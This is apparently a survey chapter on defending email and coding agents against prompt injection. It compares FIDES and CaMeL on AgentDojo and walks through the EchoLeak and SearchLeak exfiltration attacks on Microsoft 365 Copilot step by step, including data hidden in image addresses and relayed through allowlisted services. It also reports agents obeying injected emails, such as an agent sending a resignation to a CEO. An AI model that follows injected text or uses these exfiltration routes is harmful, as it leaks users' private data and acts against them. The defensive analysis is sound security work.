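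FIDES tracks data that an agent copies or summarizes, but not what an outsider can infer from the agent's behaviour. If an agent messages a recruiter only when its user is free, the message reveals something about the user's private calendar, regardless of its wording. Costa and colleagues accept this leak. Preventing it would effectively require blocking every publicly visible action once the agent had read anything secret.

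### How AgentDojo tests a defence

Researchers have tested both systems on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks in four suites: workspace (40 tasks involving email, calendars and files), Slack (21), travel (20) and banking (16). Each suite has simulated tools and data, as well as injection tasks, which are an attacker's goals for the agent, such as sending money. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) counts 35 injection tasks in the original benchmark.

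AgentDojo puts the injected text into data that the tools return. It pairs every user task with every injection task in the same suite, so the banking suite's 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks make 144 pairs. The total across all suites depends on the version of AgentDojo. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports results on 629 pairs, while *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) uses 949.

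A short program for each task checks whether the agent achieved the goal. Utility is the percentage of user tasks completed, and testers measure it with and without attacks. The attack success rate is the percentage of pairs of user task and attack in which the attacker achieved their goal. A designer needs both measures, because an agent that does nothing would stop every attack but complete no user tasks.

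AgentDojo's checks can count blocked attacks as successful and pass agents that do no useful work. One Slack attack counts as successful once the agent requests a certain tool, even if a policy then blocks the call. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill like last month's, but the details are missing and the correct response is to do nothing. An agent that can't read the transactions also does nothing, so it passes. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also consider AgentDojo's attacks weak, so a score of zero successful attacks is weak evidence that an agent would withstand a determined attacker.

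### Results for FIDES

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. The table shows the percentage of user tasks completed with no attack under way. "Undefended" means an ordinary agent without policies, and FIDES had its policies switched on. The second column is the share of tasks where the agent must read some data before choosing its next action.

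| Suite | Next action depends on data | GPT-4o, undefended | GPT-4o, FIDES | o1, undefended | o1, FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 5% | 75.0% | 59.0% | 70.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 10% | 70.0% | 41.0% | 82.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 44% | 98.8% | 52.5% | 96.2% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 43% | 93.3% | 47.6% | 87.6% | 54.3% |

Averaged over the suites, FIDES lowered task completion by 34 percentage points with GPT-4o and 23 with o1. The better model, o1, recovered many of the lost travel tasks but few of the banking tasks. Both models are now old, and a current one would probably handle variables even better, but it would not help with tasks that the policies forbid.

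In the attack tests, which used GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against the undefended agent. With FIDES's policies on, AgentDojo recorded three successful attacks, all in the Slack suite. Costa and colleagues concluded that none of the three was a real breach, because the policies had either blocked the action or deliberately allowed it.

Costa and colleagues also report a much smaller loss of utility, 6.3% with o1, but they measured it with the policies switched off. FIDES without policies let 21 attacks through in the GPT-4o tests, so this figure doesn't show how much utility a secure agent would lose.

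When Costa and colleagues added the same policies to an ordinary agent with no hidden variables, no real attack succeeded either. But with GPT-4o, that agent completed only 42% of tasks on average, while FIDES completed 50%. With o1, the advantage from hiding data grew to 16 percentage points.

### Results for CaMeL

The results for CaMeL come from several sources and vary more. Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so they quote its published scores with GPT-4o. *SecureClaw* reports results from running CaMeL's released code, adapted to the paper's own test setup. Garby and colleagues ran the banking suite three times with each of two newer models and quote a Slack result from Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova. CaMeL's policies were turned on in the banking and Slack tests.

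| Test | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| All suites, published scores | 53.6% | 0% |
| All suites, adapted code | 29.9% | 0 of 629 |
| Banking, GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| Banking, MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Slack | 33.3% | Not given |

For comparison, Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that an undefended GPT-4o agent completed 83.0% of tasks across all suites. CaMeL clearly reduces task completion by a large amount, but the exact drop is uncertain because the tests used different models and the adapted code may understate its performance. No attack succeeded in any test that measured attack success.

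Garby and colleagues also ran the banking suite with CaMeL's policies off, leaving only the isolation of its two models. The agent then completed 66.7% of tasks with GPT-5.2 and 70.8% with MiMo-v2.5, and 5 of 622 attacks succeeded. Turning the policies on stopped those 5 attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half.

The banking suite understates the value of the policies, which makes the trade-off look worse than it is. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needs an action that would never appear in a program written for the user's task, so isolation alone will usually defeat it. An attacker who knew how CaMeL worked would concentrate on the other 47, such as those where the user does want to send money and the attacker only has to change the recipient.

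CaMeL also uses more tokens, which model providers charge for. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, the median task takes 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as it would without CaMeL. It can also be slow, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) estimates that a task in which the quarantined model reviews ten emails can take more than ten seconds. The paper recommends reusing plans that are known to be safe and reading structured data with ordinary code. In internal tests, these changes cut tokens and delay by up to half.

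Costa and colleagues give no token counts for FIDES, but each question to the quarantined model adds a step, and their version sends only one question at a time.

### Which tasks fail

Many tasks fail because the policies work as intended. In several banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as to make a payment. The file is untrusted, so the policy blocks the payment once the agent has read it. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova found the same problem in the Slack suite, where many tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit".

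Other tasks fail because the labels are too crude. In one workspace task, the user wants a password reset link from the inbox. FIDES could not return the right link because Costa and colleagues had labelled the text of every email untrusted, whoever sent it. Mail servers can often authenticate a sender's address, so a real assistant could use finer labels and might complete this task safely.

GPT-4o also sometimes confused variable names. In one Slack task, it listed all the channels even though the user had named the one it needed, which unnecessarily made its context untrusted.

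Some tasks succeed when they should not. For example, a banking user asked the agent to change a password if it saw a suspicious transaction. The agent could see the amounts of recent transactions but not their descriptions, which FIDES had hidden. It treated a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without checking what the payment was for. FIDES's policies allowed the change because the agent had read only trusted data.

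One way to recover blocked tasks is to let the agent's program declare certain untrusted data trusted, which Garby and colleagues call endorsement. They built Randori, an agent that writes its endorsements into the program before it reads any outside data, so an injection cannot add one. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with policies. With Qwen3.7-plus, removing endorsement cut the completion rate from 75% to 62.5%.

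Only 2 of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded across three models. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a fraudulent request. Without endorsement, the attack failed, but a legitimate payment would also fail. A label can show that a stranger may have written a bill, but not whether the bill is genuine. The CaMeL paper reports the same attack in its own tests and treats it as outside the system's scope.

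### FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (20 May 2026) announced FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. A developer labels each data source and states, for each tool, whether it accepts untrusted input and how private its data may be. The framework then propagates the labels and checks every tool call.

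By default, the framework hides untrusted results from the main model and uses a quarantined model to process them. Developers can turn this off, which makes the agent simpler to debug and saves the cost of a second model. The policies still apply, so an agent that sorts public bug reports could follow an injected instruction to read a private file but could not post the contents without a person's approval.

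Microsoft lists four limitations:

- A tool without a label counts as trusted and public. If a developer forgets to label the tool that reads email, the policies will treat a stranger's message like the developer's own text. Microsoft is considering making unlabelled tools untrusted by default.
- Once untrusted text enters the context, the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes the text. This can block later actions that have nothing to do with it.
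- Approvals are coarse. The user sees which tool the framework blocked and which label caused the block, but not the full set of labels behind the decision.
- The quarantined model answers once and cannot hold a conversation.

Microsoft has since described experimental support for labels in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, and in GitHub's MCP server. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to tools. GitHub's server labels files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. Private repositories can still contain untrusted text, though, because employees can copy it in from outside. So far, Copilot CLI checks only selected tools from GitHub's server and none from other MCP servers.

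For tools that come without labels, Microsoft suggests inferring cautious labels from the descriptions that MCP tools can already include. Results from a tool that reaches the open internet would be untrusted, and results from a tool that requires a login would be private. This would avoid treating a tool as safe because nobody labeled it, but it would also make more runs untrusted, so the system would block more actions or ask people to approve them.

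## How email assistants in use were breached and what their makers changed

Information-flow control is meant to stop attacks like EchoLeak, the best-documented breach of an email assistant in everyday use. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs. It let an outsider steal a company's data by emailing one of its employees. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Ravia and his colleagues at Aim Labs, a security company's research group, built the attack.

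Copilot answers a question by searching the employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats for relevant passages, which it adds to the model's input. Only employees can use Copilot, but anyone can send an employee an email. The attack worked as follows:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing a prompt injection.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work, and Copilot's search returns the email along with internal documents.
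3. The model follows the injection and includes an image in its answer. The image's web address contains private data.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image, which sends the address, and the data in it, to the attacker.

Ravia calls this a zero-click attack because the employee does not have to click on anything, though they do have to use Copilot. An attacker could steal anything in the model's input, including the earlier conversation.

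Aim Labs proposed the term "LLM scope violation" for cases where an outsider's text makes a model use private data. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a commentary on Ravia's report, doubts that a new term is needed. He sees EchoLeak as an extended version of thefts that researchers had already demonstrated in other products.

### The boundaries that failed

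Copilot first ran incoming text through a classifier that looks for prompt injections. Aim's email read like ordinary instructions to an employee, so the classifier let it through. Ravia thinks such emails are inherently hard to detect, and says developers lack good collections of real injections to train classifiers on. Microsoft has released more than 370,000 prompts from a public contest in which over 800 people attacked its defences, but no collection can cover every wording. Checking the email's origin would have caught Aim's email, because the mail server can identify messages from outside the company however they are worded. Software can then label all such messages untrusted and restrict what happens to them next.

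The second failure was in retrieval, which put the email into the same input as internal documents. This kind of search chooses passages that seem relevant to the question, and an outsider can write an email that seems relevant to many questions. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) suggests that an assistant should answer from internal sources alone unless the user asks for outside mail. The injection would then never reach a model with access to the company's secrets, but an answer about a project would leave out what the client wrote last week. When an employee does ask for outside mail, the model should start with an empty context, since the earlier conversation may contain secrets.

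The attacker still needed a way to get the data out. Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, but its filter recognized only the usual way of writing a link and missed another valid one. Filters that search for forbidden patterns often fail this way. A safer design uses the code that displays the answer to identify every link, and removes any whose destination is not on an allowlist. If that code does not recognize something as a link, the employee sees plain text and has nothing to click.

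Images had the same gap, and a browser loads an image without waiting for a click. The simplest change that would have worked is never to load an image from an address the model wrote, but this would also stop Copilot from showing useful pictures from the web. Reddy and Gujral list a less restrictive option, a proxy that supplies only images with signed addresses. If the proxy signs addresses only for images it already holds, the model can't add stolen data to an address without invalidating the signature.

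The last barrier was the page's content security policy, which tells the browser where it may load images from. The attacker's website was not on the policy's list, but the list had nearly 30 entries, including every SharePoint, Teams and Bing address. One Teams service would fetch any web address it was given, so the browser sent the data to Teams, which forwarded it to the attacker. A list of exact addresses would have blocked this route, as long as it left out every service that contacts other websites on request.

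A list of allowed sites also fails if it includes a service where outsiders can store data. Willison's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes a theft from another email assistant, which allowed images from Google's document site. That site also hosts Google Forms, so an injection could make the assistant submit the contents of dozens of private emails to the attacker's form.

Copilot's list of sources might have alerted the employee, but Aim's injection kept the model from mentioning the email. Ordinary code has access to the search results, so it could list the documents without relying on the model.

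Reddy and Gujral worked from published accounts and did not test their proposals. Microsoft's filters are also proprietary, so the argument for each change is based on how the published attack worked.

### Severity, exploitation and the fix

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a database run by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates EchoLeak critical, at 9.3 out of 10. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* rates it 7.5, using a calculation that counts only the loss of confidentiality.

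Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May and took five months in all. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that this was very slow for such a flaw, partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and teach them about a new kind of attack. Reddy and Gujral date the final fix to May. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Both companies disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June.

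Microsoft's advisory reported no attacks on real users, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Aim didn't know of any victims either. But Microsoft runs the service, so outsiders can do little to check this.

Public accounts of the fix are incomplete. Reddy and Gujral say that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked type of link from external email. SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability* describes optional controls that keep external email, or email with certain sensitivity labels, away from Copilot. Blocking external email is close to the retrieval change that would have stopped EchoLeak, but it makes the assistant less useful, so each company has to decide whether the protection is worth it.

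### SearchLeak, a year later

In June 2026, the security company Varonis published *SearchLeak*, another way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot. It is a separate flaw from EchoLeak, although both attacks put private data in an image's address and send it out through a Microsoft service.

| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-2025-32711 | CVE-2026-42824 |
| Discoverer | Aim Labs | Varonis Threat Labs |
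| Source of the attacker's text | An email that Copilot retrieved | A link to Copilot's search page |
| What the victim did | Asked Copilot a question | Clicked the link |
| Why the image filter failed | It missed one way of writing an image | It ran after the browser had requested the image |
| Service that passed the data on | Teams | Bing |

Microsoft's advisory of 4 June, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), rates SearchLeak as critical but scores it 6.5 out of 10. It reports no exploitation and says that Microsoft has fully mitigated the flaw. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) adds that the US National Vulnerability Database scores it 7.5. Varonis demonstrated that an attacker could steal an email's subject line, which can be enough to take over an account if it contains a login code. Varonis says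 the attack could also have reached calendars and internal files.

The link led to a genuine Microsoft page, and Copilot treated part of the URL as a request from the user. Excluding outside mail from retrieval would not have helped. A dual LLM agent might not have helped either, because its privileged model trusts whatever arrives as the user's request. Copilot could instead have put the text from the link into the search box and waited for the user to submit it. Some users would submit it unread, so the restrictions on outgoing data would still matter.

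Microsoft had a filter for dangerous images in Copilot's answers. It turned the answer into harmless plain text, but only after the model had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it requested the image before the filter ran. Varonis recommends cleaning the output as it is displayed, which would have prevented that request.

Bing's role is harder to excuse because it was on the list of allowed image sources that Aim published in 2025, and a year later Copilot's search page still accepted images from it. Bing's image search fetches an image from any address it receives, much as the Teams service did. Microsoft had fixed the flaws that Aim reported, but a model could still write an image address that the browser would load, and the allowlist still included a service that would forward the data.

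Manus, an AI agent that users can connect to Gmail, also checked an email too late to stop an attack. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that researchers at Salt Labs emailed it a harmless piece of disguised code, which Manus ran on a server before warning the user that the email was suspicious. Salt Labs says the flaw is now fixed. Turning off the agent's ability to run code before it opened any mail would have stopped the attack even without a warning.

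### Which of Microsoft's defences depend on wording

In July 2025, a month after EchoLeak became public, Microsoft described how it defends its products against prompt injection from outside text. It separates probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. An attacker may get past a probabilistic defence by rewording the injection. The table sorts the defences Microsoft described into these two kinds.

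| Defence | How it works | Can new wording defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer writes instructions that make injection less likely | Yes |
| Spotlighting | Software marks outside text, and the system prompt tells the model not to obey it | Yes |
| Prompt Shields | A classifier looks for injections before the model answers | Yes |
| Access controls | Administrators limit which files Copilot may use | No |
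| Blocked exits | Software stops known ways of sending data out, such as certain images and links | No |
| User consent | The user approves an action before it happens | Not the software, but it may mislead the user |

Spotlighting comes in three forms. Software can put a random marker before and after the outside text, insert a special character between its words, or encode the whole text in a way the model can read. Each form makes the text's origin more obvious to the model, but none can force it to ignore an injection.

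Prompt Shields is trained on known attacks in several languages, and Microsoft keeps updating it. Microsoft acknowledges that nobody has found a deterministic way to detect prompt injection, so it designs its products assuming that some injections will get through and uses the other defences to limit the damage.

Those defences also have gaps, but they don't depend on how persuasive an injection is. Access controls protect only the data that administrators restrict, and they also stop the assistant from helping with restricted files. Blocking one way of sending data out leaves the others open. Microsoft says that when someone reports a flaw it also looks for variants, and that it had already blocked data theft through images after an earlier report by the researcher Johann Rehberger. SearchLeak used images in another way 11 months later. Blocking every image whose address the model wrote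 would have been a stronger rule than blocking the methods that researchers had reported.

Consent works differently because it adds a person's judgement. Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve the text and send it. An injection therefore can't send the email by itself, though the user may still approve a bad draft. Consent also protects only the actions it covers. In EchoLeak, the browser sent the data out when Copilot displayed an answer, so Copilot did not have to send an email or request any unusual action.

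In its account, Microsoft lists FIDES and the design patterns of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues under research, separately from the defences it says it uses in its products.

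## Rebuilding an email and calendar assistant

Blocking images and links would have closed the routes that EchoLeak and SearchLeak used to leak data. An assistant that can send email has a more obvious route, because it can email the data to the attacker.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues design an email and calendar assistant in one of their ten case studies. It searches the user's email and calendar, answers questions about them and acts on the user's behalf. The user is honest, but anyone can send an email or calendar invitation. An attacker may want to steal information, write in the user's name, or hide messages, for example by moving them to a folder the user rarely opens.

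The paper gives three example requests:

1. Summarize the current status of Project A. The assistant searches for recent emails about the project and writes a paragraph.
2. Tell the user's regular collaborators about a holiday next week. The assistant works out who they are, for example from how often they meet or email the user, and writes to them.
3. Reply to an email with the information its sender wants. The assistant reads the email, searches the user's recent mail for the answer and sends it.

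The third request gives a stranger the most influence. The sender's text determines what the assistant looks for, and the sender receives the result.

### Confirming every action

In the simplest protected design, the user reviews every consequential action before the assistant carries it out. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect this to be easy at a desktop computer, because the user has just asked for the action and is willing to check it. It is much harder through a voice assistant or a smartwatch, where the user would have to listen to the whole message and every address.

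The paper advises against exempting mail that stays inside the company, because of the risk of forged requests to coworkers.

Confirmation works well for the holiday notice. The user sees one short message and a list of names, and a stranger's name would stand out. Confirmation doesn't protect the project summary, because the assistant takes no action that needs approval. An attacker whose email mentions Project A may get a false claim into the summary, and the user will read it as part of the assistant's answer.

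Asking the user to confirm the reply catches a wrong recipient or an obviously odd message. But in this case the recipient is right, and the message can look normal while carrying private data in non-printing characters, which a model can write but a screen does not show. Even an attentive user would approve it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that catching such a message would take very fine-grained data attribution, software that traces each part of the reply to its source. They also say that attribution is hard to make robust and that users may ignore it if checking it becomes tedious.

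### Fixing the plan before reading any mail

An assistant can resist attacks that add an action if it commits to a plan after reading only the user's request. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such an attack, found by an automated attacker in tests of the agent in OpenAI's web browser. The attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's resignation to the CEO instead. OpenAI responded by training the model against such attacks and strengthening the safeguards around it. An enforced plan would have stopped this attack without better training, because a plan for an out-of-office reply has no step for writing to the CEO.

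The holiday notice needs a more flexible plan, since the assistant does not know in advance how many people it will write to. A short program can handle this:

```
people = regular_collaborators(sent_mail, accepted_meetings)
for person in people:
    send_email(to=person, body=holiday_notice)
```

The model can write the notice from the user's request alone, without reading any outside text. The list of people is the only weak point. If the code counted incoming messages, a stranger could become a "regular collaborator" by sending a lot of mail. Counting only the messages the user sent and the meetings the user accepted prevents this, though it misses a colleague who writes often but rarely gets an answer. With that change, the assistant can safely send the notice without review.

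For the project summary, a fixed plan stops an injection from deleting or sending anything, but it can still distort the answer. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that tells the model to write an empty summary. To limit this, a designer can have a separate model call summarize each email, much as in map-reduce, so that one message cannot suppress the others, and have ordinary code list the messages used.

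An assistant that only has to answer a question can also read untrusted mail directly, if it takes no consequential action afterwards. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) show this in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* with Prudentia, an agent built on FIDES that takes account of the policies that apply to it. A user asked for a summary of the day's appointments and a link for resetting a password. Prudentia noted that it would need no privileged tools after reading the text, so it opened the text without asking the user for anything. Its search for the link returned two emails, one from the service's domain and one from an AOL address. Prudentia could see both addresses before opening either message, and it opened the one from the service's domain. If it had opened the AOL message instead, the policies would still have prevented it from sending anything, but it could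 have shown the user a fraudulent link.

A fixed plan for the third request has four steps: read the email, search the user's mail, write a reply and send it to the sender. If the sender is an attacker, they can steal data without changing this plan. An injection hidden in their email can make the assistant search for more sensitive information and encode it in the reply, which the plan already sends to them.

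### Why a quarantined model still leaks

In a dual LLM design, the privileged model calls a quarantined model to identify the sender's request, then has the controller fetch matching messages. It next calls a quarantined model to write an answer from those messages and has the controller send the answer.

The quarantined model cannot send anything itself, but the controller will send whatever the model writes. To write a useful reply, the model has to read both the sender's email and the private mail that contains the answer. An injection in the email can therefore control a model that has read the user's private mail and whose output goes to the attacker. All three conditions for data theft are still present in the system, although no single model meets all of them.

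The reply can do harm even if it contains no secrets. Suppose a coworker emails a genuine question, and the assistant's search for an answer also returns a stranger's email. An injection in the stranger's email can put false information into the reply, or a request that the coworker will believe came from the user. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the reply could also contain a new prompt injection aimed at the coworker's assistant.

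A designer can reduce the leak by having one model read the sender's email and another read the user's private mail. The first model matches the sender's request to an item on a fixed menu, such as a delivery date or the status of a project that the user has listed. The second looks up the answer in the private mail without seeing the sender's email. This extends an idea from Costa and colleagues, who use fixed choices to let a planner pick its next step safely. The sender can still choose any item on the menu, so the menu should contain only things that the user would tell this sender. The second model's search must also exclude mail from strangers, because an attacker could have planted another email for it to find. Any question that does not fit the menu goes to the user.

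### Labelling mail by who may read it

Confidentiality labels address the leak more generally, because the software checks them the same way regardless of how the model came to write the reply. Emails are easy to label; in their tests, Costa and colleagues treat an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers.

In a 2026 example from Microsoft, Alex asks an agent to handle the unanswered emails in an inbox. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales. Marco has also written, and he is curious about the sales but not allowed to see the numbers yet. An agent working alone might read both emails and give Marco the figures. If a reply based on both emails may be read only by people who may read both, Marco may read it only if Priya copied him on hers.

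| | Readers of Priya's email | Readers of Marco's email | Readers of the reply | Can it go to Marco? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya wrote only to Alex | Alex, Priya | Alex, Marco | Alex | Only if Alex approves |
| Priya copied in Marco | Alex, Priya, Marco | Alex, Marco | Alex, Marco | Yes |

Even if Marco is not attacking the system, the agent could leak the numbers by trying to be helpful. The labels catch that mistake as well as an injection.

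The check is crude, though, because it ignores what a message says. If the agent has read both emails and writes "Thanks, I'll get back to you on Monday", that reply gets the same label as one full of sales figures, and Alex has to approve it. Handling each conversation in a separate context avoids many of these interruptions, because a reply based only on Marco's email can go to Marco without Alex's approval. Costa and colleagues also describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that finds which messages influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from those messages alone. The new answer is about as useful and can have a less restrictive label.

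The agent also cannot tell from reader labels whether a message is honest. An attacker can copy Alex's coworker in on a malicious email, which makes the coworker a permitted reader. If the agent then writes the coworker a forged request based on that email, the request passes the confidentiality check. Marco could also get the agent to write "Yes, I approve the extra budget" in Alex's name, which would reveal nothing secret but could commit Alex to something. Microsoft's example sends the reply automatically if Marco was on Priya's email. That is reasonable for keeping the sales figures from the wrong people, but it would be too permissive for an assistant that can make commitments on its user's behalf.

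### Who may widen the readership

Alex may sometimes want to tell Marco the sales figures. This would be impossible if the system could only narrow the list of readers, so it needs a rule for exceptions. Security researchers use the term "declassification" for a decision to let more people read something. Microsoft and Costa and colleagues use a rule called robust declassification, which allows that decision to be made only in a trusted context.

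Suppose Alex types, "Send Priya's sales preview to Marco." The agent plans the email from Alex's words alone, so it can send the preview even though Marco was not a permitted reader. If the agent instead decides to send Marco the preview after reading his email, it has to ask Alex, because Marco may have caused the decision.

Microsoft's sample policy for sending a message to a Teams channel applies the rule in this order:

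1. If the agent made the call in a trusted context, allow it.
2. If everyone in the channel may already read the content, allow it.
3. Otherwise, ask the user, and list the people who would gain access.

The policy looks up the channel's members at the time of the call, which an email assistant should also do for a group address.

This version has a gap when a quarantined model writes the message. In the third request, the privileged model has read only the user's words and some variable names, so its context is trusted and the first test passes. But the body comes from a quarantined model that has read the attacker's email. The user agreed to tell the sender something, but the sender's text determined what. A stricter policy in the paper by Costa and colleagues closes the gap by requiring every argument of the call to be trusted, including the body. The policies in their FIDES tests do not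 check arguments. For an email assistant, the stricter policy seems right whenever a message would reach new readers. The user would then have to approve every reply of the third kind that draws on mail the sender has not received.

The approval should cover only one message. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, ties each approval to the exact content, its sources and its destination, and lets the agent use it once. An injection therefore cannot change a harmless draft after it has been approved. Any correction after approval requires a new approval. The design cannot control what the recipient does with the message after delivery.

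Kolluri and colleagues considered letting the user permanently mark a piece of private data as safe to share, but decided against it because whether sharing is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. For example, Alex may be happy to share the sales figures with Marco on the day of the announcement but not the day before.

### The remaining design choices

The assistant should take recipients from the user's request or address book, never from the text of an email. This stops an injection from redirecting a message, but the assistant then has to ask the user when a client writes from a new job and gives a new address. Only the user can be allowed to add to the address book, as some mail programs save every address they encounter. Replies should go to the address that the mail server authenticated, because a sender can set a different one in the Reply-To header. Some ticketing systems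 and mailing lists rely on that header and would need an exception.

The assistant should search only the mail that the task needs. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* similarly advises users to limit an agent's access. If the user names a project, the controller can restrict the search to that project's folder, though it will miss anything the user filed elsewhere. For replies to strangers, the controller can restrict the search to messages that the stranger also received. The reply then draws only on mail the stranger already has, so the assistant can safely look up the date that both sides agreed on last month. But people usually ask for information they haven't been given, and the assistant can't provide it under this restriction.

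Software can remove invisible characters from incoming mail before a model reads it, and from outgoing mail before the user reviews it, so that what the user approves is closer to what the recipient gets. Removing all of these characters would damage legitimate messages, because Persian and several Indian languages use some of them to control how letters join, and some combined emoji also depend on them. Filtering also can't remove the small amount of data that a model can encode in its choice of ordinary words. Short replies in a fixed form leave less room for such encoding, but they sound less like the user.

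Summaries and drafts should load nothing from the internet. Microsoft suggests treating any displayed link to a website outside an allowlist as a public channel, so that the ordinary label check keeps private data out of the link. With these restrictions, users don't see pictures in summaries and drafts, and they have to open the original email to follow many of its links.

Finally, the assistant can save its messages as drafts for the user to send. This protects against most of the attacks in this case study, as long as the user reads the drafts. But nothing goes out while the user is asleep or on holiday, when an assistant that answers mail would be most useful. A good review screen would show every recipient, the messages the draft drew on and anyone who would learn something new from it.

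These protections cost money as well as taking up the user's attention. On AgentDojo's workspace tasks, Kolluri and colleagues estimate that an ordinary agent with label checks cost about 1.0 US cent per task with GPT-4o, compared with 1.7 cents for FIDES and 3.9 cents for Prudentia. The researchers had not tried to reduce these costs. Even the highest cost is small compared with the value of a few seconds of an office worker's time, so extra model calls that spare the user an approval will usually be worth paying for.

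### "Deal with my unanswered mail"

Alex's request in Microsoft's example is harder than the other three because it names no actions, so the assistant has to work out what to do from the emails. OpenAI advises users against requests like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", since broad instructions make it easier for hidden text to mislead the agent. That is sensible advice for users of an existing product, but a designer still has to decide what the assistant should do when users ignore it, because clearing an inbox is one of the main things people want an email assistant for.

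A plan written before the assistant reads the mail can list the permitted actions, but not which of them each email will require. Costa and colleagues suggest letting a quarantined model choose from a fixed set for each email, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the message. The planner receives only that choice. If the email contains a meeting request, for example, the planner has a quarantined model extract the date, time and participants in a set format, then passes the result to the calendar tool without reading it.

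The sender of a malicious email can still make the quarantined model choose any action in the set. The designer should therefore include only actions that would be harmless if a stranger triggered them. Adding a tentative event to the user's calendar meets this test, because a stranger can already propose a meeting by sending an invitation. Adding participants to the event fails it, because the calendar would then send invitations in the user's name to people the stranger chose. Forwarding an email also fails unless the user has fixed the destination in advance, for example by having all invoices sent to the accounting department.

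Some emails list tasks that the user wants done. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of a harmless email with ten tasks, each requiring a consequential action. An agent that simply read the email would have to ask for approval ten times. With Prudentia, the user can endorse the email, declaring its contents trusted, and the agent then does all ten tasks without asking again.

Endorsement is suitable when the user has just read a list from a manager. Endorsing a whole inbox would be dangerous, because one careless click would give the user's authority to every instruction in a message, including any the sender had hidden. The user should see the email exactly as the model will receive it, with invisible characters and hidden formatting removed.

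Across the AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed with GPT-5, Prudentia made an average total of 7.3 requests to the user, compared with 41.3 for FIDES and 52.0 for an ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action. Kolluri and colleagues counted these requests in runs without attackers and assumed that the user would approve them all. The figures therefore measure how many interruptions good planning can prevent, but not how well people judge the requests.

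For unanswered mail, a reasonable division of work would be:

| Step | Can the assistant do it alone? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sort messages into fixed categories | Yes, if a separate model call reads each one | A sender can misfile only that sender's message |
| Prepare draft replies | Yes, if drafts load no remote content | Nothing leaves the mailbox |
| Add a tentative event without participants | Yes | A stranger can already send an invitation |
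| Send a holding reply that the user wrote | Yes, to people in the address book | No model writes the text |
| Write a free-text reply | No | The sender could shape what the user appears to promise |
| Share information with someone new | No | An email could have caused the disclosure |
| Delete or forward messages, or invite other people | No | An attacker may want exactly this |

An assistant built this way would leave Alex with a sorted inbox and a set of drafts. Alex would still need to read each draft before sending it, but would no longer have to find the information or write the first version. The holding replies could go out while Alex was away. Marco would get one, and Alex would decide later whether to send the sales figures.

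## Confining a coding agent on a developer's machine

An email assistant has so few actions that its designer can decide in advance which ones a stranger may trigger. A coding agent usually has a shell, a text interface for running any program on the computer, so nobody can list everything it might do. Its designer has to instead limit what those programs can reach.

### Hostile text and hostile code

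Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a coding agent that reads online documentation, installs software packages, and writes and pushes commits. The developer is honest, but an attacker writes something the agent will read or run, such as a documentation page, a package the project depends on, or a file in a repository the developer has downloaded. A successful attacker can make the agent write insecure code, add a malicious package, or send out private data in a commit or a web request.

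The agent normally runs under the developer's account, which often holds server login keys and tokens for GitHub and cloud services. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent can use any files, credentials and network connection available where it runs. If the network connection is open, the agent meets all three conditions for data theft.

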